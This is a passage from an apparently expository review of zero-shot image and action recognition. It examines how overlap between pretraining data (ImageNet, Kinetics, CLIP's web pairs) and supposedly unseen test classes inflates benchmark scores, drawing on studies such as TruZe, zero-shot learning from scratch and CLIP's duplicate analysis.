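Better descriptions offer another way to distinguish an unseen class from its relatives. Bujwid and Sullivan (2021), in *Large-Scale Zero-Shot Image Classification from Rich and Diverse Textual Descriptions*, matched ImageNet classes to Wikipedia articles and averaged the word vectors in each article. They tested on the 500 unseen classes with the most images, using frozen ResNet-101 features. With the strongest method they tried, replacing class names with articles raised hit@1 from 16.0% to 22.3% and hit@5 from 38.6% to 50.5%. The same change raised hit@5 from 27.3% to 45.3% for a simple method modelled on DeViSE, which was higher than the strongest method scored with class names.

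Some unseen classes match the same article as a trained class, so their descriptions are identical. For example, the unseen class "mountain tent" and the trained class "backpacking tent" both match the article "Tent". Removing every such test class left 439 of the 500 and lowered Hit@1 with articles from 22.3% to 19.9%, which means that the 61 removed classes had averaged about 39%. With class names, the removed classes had averaged only about 21%, and accuracy on the rest was 15.7%. Articles were therefore especially helpful for near-duplicates of trained classes, but they still outperformed class names by about four points on the remaining classes.

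In a harsher test, Bujwid and Sullivan left a whole branch of the hierarchy, animals, out of the zero-shot training set. Accuracy on unseen animals dropped dramatically, while leaving out the same number of other classes had no comparable effect. The ResNet had still trained on all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, including animals, so the image features cannot explain the drop. The method could not learn to link animal descriptions to those features from classes such as tools and furniture. *Webly Supervised Semantic Embeddings for Large Scale Zero-Shot Learning* (2020) reports a similar difficulty with woody plants, a branch which in its test had many unseen classes and no seen ones.

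### Using relatives or relying on them

There is a good case that the hop test measures the right ability, since knowledge transfers best from seen to unseen classes when they are alike. Wang and colleagues introduce the task with the okapi, which a person can recognize from a description that mentions zebra stripes and a deer-like face. A class's position in WordNet also describes it without pictures, so a system that uses that position to name a bull shark correctly has succeeded at the task.

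That defence is weaker for the two-hop set, which contains no siblings. The system has already learned to recognise tiger sharks from labelled examples, so to label one "shark" it only needs to know that tiger sharks are sharks. A child class such as the cathartids requires something new only if the system must separate it from other vultures. The lookup table is marked correct on a cathartid whenever its random tie-break picks the right class.

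The two-hop results therefore measure how well a method uses WordNet more than how well it recognises new kinds of object. The graph networks lose most of their advantage when the test classes have no close relatives among the training classes. They can still recognise such classes, but simple linear methods do so nearly as well.

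## 2018 to 2024: Training without ImageNet, and retraining without the unseen classes

The proposed splits and the ImageNet tests keep the names of unseen classes out of the pretraining data, but the features still come from more than a million labelled photographs. Removing shared names also doesn't show how much of a zero-shot score depends on them. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers trained image networks without outside data, removed pretraining classes that matched the test classes, and trained the same network twice, once with the unseen classes and once without.

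### Zero-shot learning from scratch

In *Zero-Shot Learning from scratch (ZFS)*, Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019) proposed the strictest rule, that no weight in the system may contain information from outside the benchmark's training split. For CUB, the image network therefore starts from random weights and learns only from photographs of the 150 seen species. Sylvain et al. didn't consider the idea new, but named it because other researchers had been ignoring it.

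They call the ImageNet network a nuisance variable, something that affects the result but is not the subject of the experiment. They see zero-shot learning mainly as a way to study how a system learns concepts that carry over to new classes, and they care less about the best possible score. Researchers have spent years tuning pretrained networks for ImageNet accuracy, so when a zero-shot method does well on top of one, it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the method and how much from the tuning. Class overlap is only one of their concerns, so a pretrained network with no overlap would still break their rule.

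Sylvain and colleagues also mention a reasonable counterargument, that pretraining has a parallel in human learning. People see many different things before they recognise an unfamiliar animal from a description.

### Learning parts instead of whole birds

Without ImageNet, the network has to learn everything from a few thousand pictures. Sylvain and colleagues guessed that it would generalize best if it learned to represent the parts of objects. Birds from a seen class and an unseen class may both have a yellow beak or black wings, and differ only in how these parts are combined.

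To encourage this, they add a second loss partway through the network. In their version of AlexNet, the third layer produces a 27 × 27 grid with 384 numbers at each position, and each position covers a small patch of the image. A small classifier predicts either the class or its attributes from these local numbers. Training minimises the sum of this local loss and the network's main loss. They then freeze the network and train a prototypical network on its output. The prototypical network maps images and attribute lists into a common space and picks the nearest class.

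They tried several main losses. One was ordinary classification of the seen classes. Another came from Deep InfoMax, which needs no labels and trains the network so that a patch can be matched to the image it came from. It raises a lower bound on the information that the summary of an image, g, shares with its patches, l:

I(g; l) ≥ E[T(g, l)] − log E[exp T(g, l′)]

Here T is a small network that scores pairs, l is a patch from the same image as g, and l′ is a patch from a different image. If T scores every true pair (g, l) as 2 and every false pair (g, l′) as 0, the bound is 2 − log 1 = 2. If T scores all pairs as 2, the bound is 2 − log e² = 0.

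Their longer paper, *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning*, adds a version called class matching, in which the patch comes from another photograph of the same class and false pairs come from different classes. This favours features that all photographs of a class share over the background of a single photograph.

The table compares these systems with two results from the 2017 comparison by Xian and colleagues, which used frozen ResNet-101 features. All the results use the proposed split. The named from-scratch rows use the AlexNet-like network.

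| System | CUB | AwA2 | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch: class labels | 30.5% | 46.5% | 33.0% |
| From scratch: class labels, local attribute loss | 34.9% | 52.8% | 36.9% |
| From scratch: variational autoencoder | 12.1% | 29.2% | 14.6% |
| From scratch: Deep InfoMax | 23.9% | 38.7% | 31.7% |
| From scratch: Deep InfoMax, local attribute loss | 33.4% | 45.5% | 39.1% |
| From scratch: class matching | 35.8% | 45.8% | 35.7% |
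| From scratch: class matching, local attribute loss | 40.1% | 46.6% | 37.4% |
| Best from-scratch result of any kind | 40.1% | 52.8% | 43.1% |
| Pretrained: average of 13 methods | 44.5% | 53.0% | 48.1% |
| Pretrained: Structured Joint Embedding | 53.9% | 61.9% | 53.7% |

The best from-scratch systems come close to the average pretrained one, and match it on AwA2. They trail Structured Joint Embedding by 14 points on CUB, 9 on AwA2 and 11 on SUN. Shared class names cannot explain this gap, because the proposed split has none. The gap reflects what the pretrained network learned from ImageNet's other classes, along with some differences unrelated to ImageNet. The from-scratch networks were much smaller than ResNet-101 and used images of only 128 × 128 pixels, which probably lowered their accuracy somewhat. But the "best" row takes the highest of 56 results for each dataset, which overstates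 their typical performance.

Sylvain and colleagues call their animal dataset AwA2 but give its size as 30,475 images, which is the size of AwA1. They probably did use AwA2, since training from scratch requires photographs, which AwA1 did not supply.

The evidence for learning parts is mixed. On CUB, zero-shot accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with how well a network's local features identified 15 marked body parts, such as the beak and tail. A second measure was how much better an image's features fit a sum of separate vectors, one for each attribute of its class, than a similar sum for randomly assigned attributes. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.90 on CUB, 0.60 on AwA2 and 0.30 on SUN. The correlation may be weak on SUN because its attributes are averaged over each class and may not apply to a particular photograph.

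Autoencoders are a counterexample. With the smaller of the two networks, the local attribute loss raised one autoencoder's score for identifying bird parts from 0.07 to 0.33 (1 is perfect), but its zero-shot accuracy on CUB rose only from 12.1% to 13.5%. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* suggests that an autoencoder also has to keep information about every pixel, including the background, to reconstruct an image, and that local features help only if they also carry information about the class.

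Training from scratch didn't remove every nuisance variable either. With the AlexNet-like network, the plain classifier scored 37.4% on AwA2 and 23.6% on SUN in the first paper, and 46.5% and 33.0% in the second, though both papers list the same image size, batch size and learning rate. This nine-point difference between nominally identical baselines is about as large as the gap between the baseline and Structured Joint Embedding on AwA2.

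### Removing matching actions from video data

Researchers working on zero-shot action recognition encountered the overlap problem a little later than those working on photographs. They usually test on the benchmarks UCF101, which has 101 actions, and HMDB51, which has 51. Most take their features from a network pretrained on Kinetics, a larger collection of labelled video clips with 400 actions in its first version and 700 in a later one.

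Roitberg, Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Fair Evaluation of Zero-Shot Action Recognition Using External Data*, found that external datasets tend to contain actions very similar to the test actions, and that this strongly affects accuracy. They removed such actions automatically, using the similarity between pairs of labels within one dataset as a guide. The reasoning seems to be that two labels in the same dataset name different actions even if their wording is close, so their similarity indicates how close an external label can be to a test label without naming the same action. After filtering, external data still consistently improved accuracy on HMDB51, especially when combined with the benchmark's own seen classes.

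Brattoli, Tighe and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Zero-shot Video Classification*, used a fixed threshold instead. They removed a training class s if its name was too close to the name of any test class u:

min over u of D(φ(s), φ(u)) < 0.05

Here φ is the word vector of a name and D is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine). Two names match only if the cosine between their vectors is above 0.95, so the wording has to be almost the same. Removing the matching classes left 664 of the 700 Kinetics classes in one version of the training set and 605 in another. Brattoli and colleagues did not train on all 700, so we can't tell from their results how much the removed classes would have helped. For comparison, they list an accuracy of 23.1% on HMDB51 for Roitberg and colleagues.

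If researchers remove classes from the training set, they may have to retrain the network for a new test set. *End-to-End Semantic Video Transformer for Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2022) argues that it is far easier to remove the overlapping classes from the test set, because the training classes are already known. Its test set has 30 classes, drawn from UCF101, HMDB51 and ActivityNet.

Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2021), in *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition*, had also changed the test. Their split, TruZe, moves an action to the seen classes if it matches one of the 400 Kinetics actions by name, meaning or appearance. "Archery" has the same name in Kinetics, while "cricket shot" and "cricket bowling" fall under the broader Kinetics action "playing cricket". To check appearance, they ran the clips through I3D, a video network trained on Kinetics, and recorded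 which Kinetics label it predicted. It labelled clips of "apply eye makeup" as "filling eyebrows", which was also the closest Kinetics label in meaning, so that action moved too.

They set no numerical threshold and confirmed the less obvious matches by hand. They kept "pizza tossing" as an unseen class, for example, because nobody tosses a pizza in the Kinetics clips of "making pizza". They found matches for 70 of the 101 actions in UCF101 and 29 of the 51 in HMDB51. A third benchmark, Olympics, had matches for 13 of its 16 actions, so they dropped it.

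Matching classes between datasets is partly a matter of judgement. Huang and colleagues, who matched classes with the same or similar names, counted 61 matches with Kinetics in UCF101 and 28 in HMDB51. An earlier list made by hand treated "typing" as absent from Kinetics, although many of the typing clips show people at computers and Kinetics has the class "using computer". A rule based on word vectors could easily miss this match too. Comparing class lists also can't detect individual images that appear in both datasets. A CUB photograph could in principle be in ImageNet under another label, even if its species is absent from ImageNet-1K. Training from scratch rules this out, unlike the proposed split.

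### How much accuracy fell

Gowda and colleagues compared TruZe with ten random splits with the same numbers of seen and unseen classes. On average, about 21 of the 31 unseen actions in a random UCF101 split would have a match in Kinetics, as would about 12 or 13 of the 22 in a random HMDB51 split. Each cell gives accuracy on the random splits first, then on TruZe.

| Method | UCF101 | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|
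| Latem (several compatibility matrices) | 21.4% → 15.5% | 17.8% → 9.4% |
| SynC | 22.1% → 15.3% | 18.1% → 11.6% |
| BiDiLEL (shared space for clips and labels) | 21.3% → 15.7% | 18.4% → 10.5% |
| OD (generated features) | 28.4% → 22.9% | 30.6% → 21.7% |
| End-to-end training (Brattoli and colleagues) | 46.6% → 45.5% | 33.2% → 31.5% |
| CLASTER (clusters of clips and labels) | 47.1% → 45.2% | 36.6% → 33.2% |

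Every method did worse on TruZe. The system of Brattoli and colleagues, which had already excluded Kinetics classes with matching names, lost the least, at 1.1 and 1.7 points. It should have lost more if TruZe's unseen actions were simply much harder to recognise. But CLASTER also lost little without excluding those classes, so the size of the loss depends on the method as well as on the overlap.

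Gowda and colleagues then repeated the comparison with improved dense trajectories, hand-designed features that track points through a clip and describe their motion. These features involve no pretraining, so any difference between the splits has to come from the choice of classes. The difference was negligible with these features and clear with I3D. The AwA comparison lacked a good control like this one. The control probably covers only UCF101, because it used human attribute annotations to describe the actions, and Gowda and colleagues had none for HMDB51, where the losses were generally larger.

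When seen classes were also possible answers, switching from the usual split to TruZe lowered OD's accuracy on unseen HMDB51 actions from 34.1% to 24.7% but raised it on seen ones from 58.5% to 62.8%. All the seen actions in TruZe had a match in Kinetics, so this is what one would expect if pretraining helps most with the actions it included. The change of split also mattered when systems got a few labelled examples of each new action. With one example for each of five HMDB51 actions, the best system tested scored 50.5% on the usual split and 33.5% on TruZe.

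Huang and colleagues used a different design that compares overlapping and truly unseen actions within one test. Half of their unseen UCF101 actions had a match in the pretraining data and half did not, and HMDB51 was split almost as evenly. They measured the advantage of the overlapping actions relative to average accuracy:

gain = (A_overlap − A_new) / average of the two

If a system scores 30% on overlapping actions and 20% on new ones, the gain is the difference divided by the mean, 10/25 = 40%. Some of that gain could arise because the overlapping actions are easier, so Huang and colleagues subtract the gain that the same method shows with hand-designed features. If that is 15%, they attribute the remaining 25 percentage points to pretraining. The subtraction addresses the objection that giant pandas might be easy to recognise whichever network supplies the features.

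On UCF101 with human-made attributes, the remainder was between about 10 and 52 points, depending on the method and the pretrained network. With word vectors it was usually smaller, and for ConSE with Kinetics features it was negative (−12). These figures are relative, so a 40-point gain at an average accuracy of 20% is 8 percentage points of accuracy.

They also tested whether more overlap gives higher scores. When they raised the share of overlapping actions in UCF101 from about 35% to 50%, BiDiLEL's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 22.8% with features from a network pretrained on sports videos. With hand-designed features, accuracy barely changed (16.6% and 16.5%).

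The results on HMDB51 are harder to reconcile. Huang and colleagues found gains of 6 to 10 points with the sports network, but with networks pretrained on Kinetics, only BiDiLEL showed any gain. Huang and colleagues suggest that HMDB51's cluttered clips, often with several people in view, look too different from the Kinetics clips for the overlap to help. But Gowda and colleagues found that the three older methods tested by both groups lost 6.5 to 8.4 points on HMDB51 when they removed the matches with Kinetics. Perhaps TruZe's remaining HMDB51 actions are harder for reasons unrelated to pretraining. The end-to-end system's small loss is some evidence against this, so the size of the effect on HMDB51 remains unclear.

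### Training ResNet-50 with and without the unseen classes

The most direct test is to keep the benchmark fixed and change only the pretraining data. Wen and Brbić (2024), in *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery*, did this with Office-31, a dataset of 31 kinds of office object shown in Amazon product pictures, webcam images and images from a better camera. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet and another on ImageNet without the classes that corresponded to unseen Office-31 classes. To exclude "desk chair", for example, they removed "desk", "barber chair", "folding chair" and "rocking chair".

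| Pretraining data | Seen classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 79.5% | 56.4% |
| ImageNet without the unseen classes | 79.6% | 55.8% |

Accuracy on the unseen classes fell by 0.6 points. Even this may overstate the effect of the overlap, since the second network also trained on fewer images. Wen and Brbić concluded that pretraining on the unseen classes affects performance only marginally, but that the problem needs further study. The choice of network made a much larger difference. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies works out at about 66% for either version of ResNet-50, whereas their main system, which used features from the much larger model CLIP, scored around 85%.

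Open-world discovery differs from zero-shot learning in ways that could hide an effect of overlap. The system gets labelled pictures of the seen classes from one setting and unlabelled pictures of all the classes from another. It groups the unlabelled pictures into clusters, matches some clusters to seen classes and treats the rest as new classes. It then trains further on the same pictures. No attributes or word vectors describe the new classes, and the system never has to name them. Wen and Brbić score the system by pairing the clusters with the true classes in the way that gives the highest accuracy.

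Leaving the same classes out of pretraining could do more damage in a zero-shot test than in a discovery test. If the features separate an unseen class poorly, a discovery system can use unlabelled pictures to correct them, whereas a zero-shot system normally has none. The discovery system can also form a usable cluster without learning how the class relates to a description.

### A small effect and a large difference between splits

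At first sight, Wen and Brbić's 0.6 points are hard to square with the 16.5 points that methods lost on average when Xian and colleagues replaced the AwA1 split. But the two experiments measure different quantities. If a share q of the old unseen classes overlaps with the pretraining data, and pretraining on a class adds e points to its accuracy, then roughly

difference between splits = d + q × e

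where d is the difference that would remain with a network that had trained on none of the unseen classes. It includes the effects of easier test animals and of different training animals. Retraining the network on a fixed benchmark removes d and leaves q × e.

On AwA1, q is 0.6, so 16.5 = d + 0.6e. If pretraining adds 25 points to an overlapping class, the change of classes accounts for only 1.5 of the 16.5 points, but if it adds 5, the change of classes accounts for 13.5. The difference between splits is consistent with both. A very small e on Office-31 doesn't show that e is small on AwA1, because e may differ between office objects and animals.

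The results may differ partly because the studies left different numbers of related classes in the pretraining data. Yosinski and colleagues, who withheld about half of the ImageNet-1K classes, measured a much larger drop in accuracy when the remaining classes were unlike the ones they tested. Wen and Brbić removed far fewer classes, and their second network still trained on many other man-made objects, which probably supplied most of the features needed for office equipment. Removing a few classes could reduce accuracy more on a benchmark with finer distinctions.

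The size of the effect also depends on the method. On the same HMDB51 splits, OD lost 8.9 points and CLASTER lost 3.4. Even an exact measurement for one system would therefore be a poor correction for another system's published scores.

### Three responses to the problem

Banning all outside pretraining is a sound way to study learning, because it excludes shared classes, close relatives and duplicate pictures without anyone having to define a match. But a practical system for recognising new animals would use the best features available, so results from a small network trained on a few thousand pictures may not carry over to it. The results from scratch show that zero-shot learning is possible without ImageNet, though scores are perhaps 9 to 14 points lower than with a good pretrained system. How much of that gap is due to the smaller network is unknown.

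Removing only the matching classes from the test set keeps the strong features. The UCF101 experiments are the best support for doing so, because two groups found an advantage for overlapping classes that largely disappeared with hand-designed features. However, this leaves fewer test classes to choose from and requires some arbitrary decisions about what counts as a match. TruZe leaves 31 unseen actions in UCF101 and 22 in HMDB51, and a larger pretraining set would leave fewer. Removing the classes from the pretraining data instead preserves the test set but requires training a new network, which not every research group can afford. Gowda and colleagues found that newer pretrained networks improved accuracy on TruZe by at most 0.8 points, so being able to switch to a newer network is convenient but doesn't improve accuracy much.

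The evidence that overlap has a small effect comes from one comparison on one dataset of common objects, in a task that gives the system pictures of the new classes. That comparison is a good reason to doubt that overlap always inflates results by a large amount, but given the results on UCF101, it doesn't justify ignoring overlap in zero-shot tests.

Huang and colleagues are more permissive, suggesting that researchers could choose a network because knowledge from its pretraining raises accuracy, as long as they do so openly. This makes sense for someone building an action recogniser, who has no reason to refuse useful training data. But actions that overlap with the pretraining data are still not unseen, so accuracy on them would have to be reported separately.

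For AwA1, the direct experiment would be to retrain ResNet-101 without chimpanzees, leopards and the other four overlapping animals, then run the same zero-shot methods on the standard split. An easier check, as in the video studies, would be to run those methods on both splits with AwA1's original hand-designed features. If accuracy fell by a similar proportion, the reason for the drop would be that the new unseen animals are harder to recognise. If it barely changed, most of the 16.5-point drop would be due to pretraining.

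## Since 2021: Larger pretraining sets and the meaning of an unseen class

Xian and colleagues chose unseen classes for their proposed splits that were not in ImageNet-1K, but did not check them against any other dataset. Since 2021, researchers have also taken image features from networks trained on all of ImageNet, on unlabelled photographs, and on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. These collections probably contain many pictures of the animals in AwA2's unseen classes.

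### ImageNet-21K and the proposed splits

Nobody seems to have published a count of the unseen classes from the proposed splits that appear in ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection. All ten of AwA2's unseen classes (sheep, dolphin, bat, seal, blue whale, rat, horse, walrus, giraffe and bobcat) probably do, because each has its own WordNet entry and ImageNet-21K covers common animals thoroughly. Many of CUB's unseen birds are probably there too. SUN's overlap is harder to guess because its classes are scenes and most ImageNet labels name objects.

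If that is right, pretraining on ImageNet-21K undoes the 2017 repair of AwA2, and all ten unseen animals now overlap with the pretraining classes, up from six before the repair.

The problem became a practical one with the vision transformer. Alamri and Dutta (2021), in *Multi-Head Self-Attention via Vision Transformer for Zero-Shot Learning*, describe their system as the first to use one for zero-shot learning. It cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of 1,024 numbers and adds information about the patch's position. The lists then pass through 24 layers. In each layer, learned matrices turn every patch's list into a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all patches stacked into Q, K and V, the layer computes

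Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. QKᵀ scores how relevant each patch is to every other patch, and softmax turns those scores into weights that add up to 1. Each patch then receives a weighted average of all the values, so a patch showing a beak can use information from one showing a tail, however far apart they are. An extra list collects information about the whole image, and the system predicts the attributes from it. It picks the class whose attributes have the highest cosine similarity with the prediction.

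The system's harmonic mean was 65.8% on AwA2, 71.0% on CUB and 49.3% on SUN. The best earlier results that Alamri and Dutta list are 65.5%, 67.2% and 39.4%. Their implementation details include the network's size (307 million weights) but not its pretraining data. That data was probably ImageNet-21K, which was used to train the public vision transformer weights that Radford, Kim and colleagues tested in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). If so, overlap between the pretraining classes and the unseen classes could explain part of the improvement, although the improvement was smallest on AwA2, where the overlap would be most complete.

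*Implicit and Explicit Attention for Zero-Shot Learning* (2021) uses a ResNet-101 and a vision transformer, both "pretrained on ImageNet", but does not specify which version. *Using Fictitious Class Representations to Boost Discriminative Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes the unseen classes of the proposed splits as "truly unseen to the whole learning pipeline". That is correct for a network pretrained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, but not for one pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

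*DUET* (2022) uses two transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1K, DeiT and Swin, instead of the original vision transformer, which it notes was pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Its stated reason is that DeiT performs about as well, but the choice also keeps the proposed splits valid. Transformers do not automatically raise zero-shot accuracy. When *DUET* replaced ResNet-101 with its transformers in an older method called ABP, accuracy on unseen classes dropped by 10.9% on CUB, 9.9% on AwA2 and 18.2% on SUN. The transformer design alone is therefore a poor explanation for gains like those of Alamri and Dutta. Fine-tuning, network size and pretraining data are all possible causes.

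Radford and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of what ImageNet-21K adds. They used labelled images from each test dataset to fit linear classifiers to the frozen features of many networks, including three wide 101-layer ResNets of similar design.

| Network | Pretraining | Birdsnap (500 bird species) | Flowers | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-S | ImageNet-1K, with labels | 57.8% | 92.6% | 54.7% |
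| BiT-M | ImageNet-21K, with labels | 72.4% | 99.6% | 57.4% |
| SimCLRv2 | ImageNet-1K, without labels | 57.5% | 95.4% | 64.6% |

ImageNet-21K added 14.6 points for birds but only 2.7 for cars. If the benefit came only from more photographs, cars should have gained more, so the content of the additional classes probably matters. These classifiers were trained on labelled pictures of every species, so the gain in a zero-shot test on CUB could be quite different. Still, a difference this large means CUB scores based on ImageNet-21K features are not comparable with those based on ImageNet-1K features.

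ImageNet-21K has more images as well as more classes. *Learning Visual Representations with Caption Annotations* (2020) tests the two separately on a smaller scale, using a VGG-16 network. With 100,000 pretraining images, increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,000 raised the network's best accuracy over seen and unseen classes together from 15.7% to 18.3% on CUB and from 33.3% to 34.9% on AwA2. Pretraining on all 1.3 million images of the 1,000 classes raised it further, to 24.4% and 38.9%, so adding images helped more than adding classes. The paper nevertheless describes ImageNet features as having an unfair advantage over features learned from captions, because ImageNet-1K includes 59 bird classes and most of the AwA2 animals.

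### Features learned without labels

DINO (2021) and its successor DINOv2 are vision transformers that learn from unlabelled photographs. Training makes two altered versions of a photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and adjusts the network so that its output for one version matches a second network's output for the other. The second network's weights are a slowly updated average of the first's. SimCLRv2 also learns to match altered versions of the same photograph, but it pushes apart the features of different photographs.

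If the training photographs come from the web, they will include plenty of horses and giraffes, but the training procedure does not use their names. Whether those classes still count as unseen depends on the definition. Zero-shot learning rules out labelled images of the unseen classes, and this training uses none. But researchers also distinguish inductive methods from transductive ones. *Generalizability and robustness evaluation of attribute-based zero-shot learning* (Rossi, Fiorentino and colleagues, 2024) defines an inductive method as one with no images of unseen classes in training, whereas a transductive method may also use unlabelled images of those classes. If the definition covers pretraining, a zero-shot system built on web-trained DINO features is transductive, even if its own training uses only seen classes.

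Unlabelled pictures probably give less of an advantage than labelled ones. Training on labels pushes a network to make its classes linearly separable, while DINO's training doesn't require it to separate horses and zebras as classes. SimCLRv2's results fit this view. Its features were about as good as BiT-S's for birds and 9.9 points better for cars. Kornblith and colleagues had found that training on ImageNet-1K's broad labels can damage the features for cars.

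Nobody seems to have directly compared the zero-shot results of DINO networks trained with and without pictures of the unseen classes, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

### How CLIP matches images with captions

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. They collected the pairs by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries, with up to 20,000 pairs per query. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, and all WordNet synsets not already on the list. They therefore covered the name of every ImageNet class, and must also have covered the unseen animals of AwA2.

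CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, both from random weights. The image encoder is a ResNet or a vision transformer, and the text encoder is a transformer that reads the caption. A learned matrix after each encoder converts its output into a vector, with the same number of dimensions for images and captions. CLIP scales both vectors to length 1, so the dot product of an image's vector and a caption's vector is their cosine similarity.

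Training takes a batch of 32,768 pairs at a time and compares every image with every caption. The probability that image i belongs with caption j is

pᵢⱼ = exp(s Iᵢ · Tⱼ) / Σₖ exp(s Iᵢ · Tₖ)

where s is a learned scale that starts at about 14 and cannot exceed 100. For each image, the loss is −log pᵢᵢ, which is small when the image's own caption gets most of the probability. A second loss does the same for each caption across all the images, and training minimises the average of the two.

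Suppose a batch had only two captions, and a photograph of a horse had a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with the other. At the initial scale, the correct caption would get a probability of 67%. At a scale of 100, it would get 99%, so small differences in similarity can give CLIP confident predictions.

Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the words of each caption in order. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler system that predicted which words occurred, regardless of their order. A system trained to match whole captions to images learned four times faster than the simpler one. Even so, the largest vision transformer took 12 days to train on 256 graphics cards.

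To classify a photograph, CLIP turns each class name into a sentence, such as "A photo of a horse." The text encoder converts each sentence into a list of numbers, the image encoder does the same for the photograph, and CLIP picks the class whose list is most similar to the photograph's. This similarity is another version of the compatibility score, with θ(x) from the image encoder and φ(y) from the text encoder. Earlier systems learned the weights connecting the two only from images of the seen classes. CLIP learns all its weights from one set of 400 million image-text pairs, with no division into seen and unseen classes.

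The sentence improves accuracy partly because it resembles a caption more than a single word does. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare class names, and averaging over 80 sentences added another 3.5. Context also helps with ambiguous words. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and "boxer" can be a dog or an athlete. Earlier systems based on word vectors had the same difficulty with "queen" and "cairn".

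### From unseen classes to unseen datasets

Radford and colleagues acknowledge that zero-shot learning in computer vision usually means recognising unseen classes. They use "zero-shot" more broadly to include generalisation to unseen datasets, or zero-shot transfer. In this sense, CLIP can be zero-shot on ImageNet even if its training data had thousands of captioned pictures of every ImageNet class, as long as it was not trained on ImageNet's labelled training images.

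The best version of CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images. Visual N-Grams, an earlier system of this kind, reached 11.5%. CLIP also made 95% fewer errors than Visual N-Grams on aYahoo, the source of the 12 unseen classes in aPY's standard split.

Frome and colleagues used features learned from ImageNet-1K, whereas CLIP learned its features from web data and was tested on ImageNet-1K. CLIP's score of 76.2% can't be compared with the hit@1 of about 3% that graph networks reached on the full set of unseen ImageNet classes. The number of possible answers differs, and CLIP was trained on captioned images of the test classes, while the older systems had no labelled images of theirs.

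In a small comparison with people, five volunteers who were given only the names of 37 cat and dog breeds identified 54% of the photographs correctly on average. With one example picture of each breed, they reached 76%. CLIP scored 93.5% without examples from the dataset, but it had trained on web pictures, and Radford and colleagues suspect that pets are common in them. Its score is closer to that of someone who already knows the breeds than to that of someone seeing them for the first time.

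CLIP did worse on images unlike those in its training data. It classified 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, a lower accuracy than that of a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched the training data and found almost no pictures resembling MNIST digits. The captions must have included words like "one" and "two" many times, so only the digits' appearance was unfamiliar. This suggests that CLIP depends on having seen similar pictures, though 88% is still far above the 10% expected from guessing.

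Even the claim about unseen datasets needs a qualification, because while developing CLIP, Radford and colleagues repeatedly checked its accuracy on full validation sets with thousands of labelled examples. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic for a true zero-shot problem.

### The search for duplicate images

Radford and colleagues were concerned that copies of the test images themselves might be in CLIP's training data. They did not remove them before training, since that would have required knowing every future test in advance. Instead they searched for duplicates afterwards, divided each test set into overlapping and clean images, and measured how far the overlap had raised overall accuracy:

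A_all − A_clean = r (A_overlap − A_clean)

where r is the share of overlapping images. Nine of the 35 datasets had no detected overlap. The median overlap was 2.2% and the mean 3.2%. The largest, 21.5%, was in Country211, a test of recognising where a photograph was taken, but it raised accuracy there by only 0.2 points. The largest increase was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, where 12.1% of the images overlapped. By the formula, overlapping Birdsnap images were about 5 points easier for CLIP than clean ones, while the difference for Country211 was only about 1 point. Radford and colleagues suggest a reason for the small effect on Country211, which is that the captions of the duplicates often did not mention the location.

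The increase was above 0.1 points on only seven datasets and statistically significant on two. The analysis is good evidence that copied test images explain very little of CLIP's accuracy, but Radford and colleagues point out two weaknesses. They could not check how many duplicates their detector missed among 400 million images, and the overlapping images may differ from the rest in difficulty. In a video dataset, for instance, many of the "duplicates" were plain black frames between scenes, so accuracy on the overlapping images was about 20% lower.

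More fundamentally, a search for duplicates cannot detect class overlap. A test photograph of a horse counts as clean even if the training data contains 10,000 other captioned photographs of horses. When Radford and colleagues built their duplicate detector, they first compared images using CLIP's own features, but this flagged different footballs, or different flowers of the same species, as nearly identical. These were false positives for a duplicate search, so the team trained another network to match each image only with altered copies of itself. A check for unseen classes, however, would need to find training images such as another flower of the same species.

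### Accuracy and the frequency of a class

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 tests occurred in five public training sets, which range from about 3 million to 400 million image–text pairs. The concepts included the class names of ImageNet, CUB and the action benchmark UCF101.

A caption can mention a horse that is not in the picture or omit one that is. Udandarao and colleagues therefore searched the captions for each concept's words, ran an automatic tagger called RAM++ on the images, and counted only the pairs in which both the search and the tagger found the concept. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the training set, the concepts found in the image and the caption did not overlap.

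They compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models and the output quality of 24 image generators. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency f:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ f

Suppose accuracy is 30% for a class with 100 pictures and b is 10 points. Accuracy would then be 40% for a class with 1,000 pictures and 50% for one with 10,000. The first ten-point gain takes 900 more pictures, and the next takes another 9,000. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that much of these models' success comes from having the test concepts in their training data, and that their results therefore do not amount to zero-shot generalisation.

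The pattern held across classification and retrieval, several network designs and all the training sets, and also for models trained entirely on 30 million artificial images and captions. But a correlation with frequency doesn't show that frequency is the cause. Common things may be easier to recognise or have clearer names. Class frequencies are also strongly correlated between training sets (from 0.63 to 0.97), so a class that is rare in one is usually rare in the others. This makes it hard to separate a class's frequency from its difficulty.

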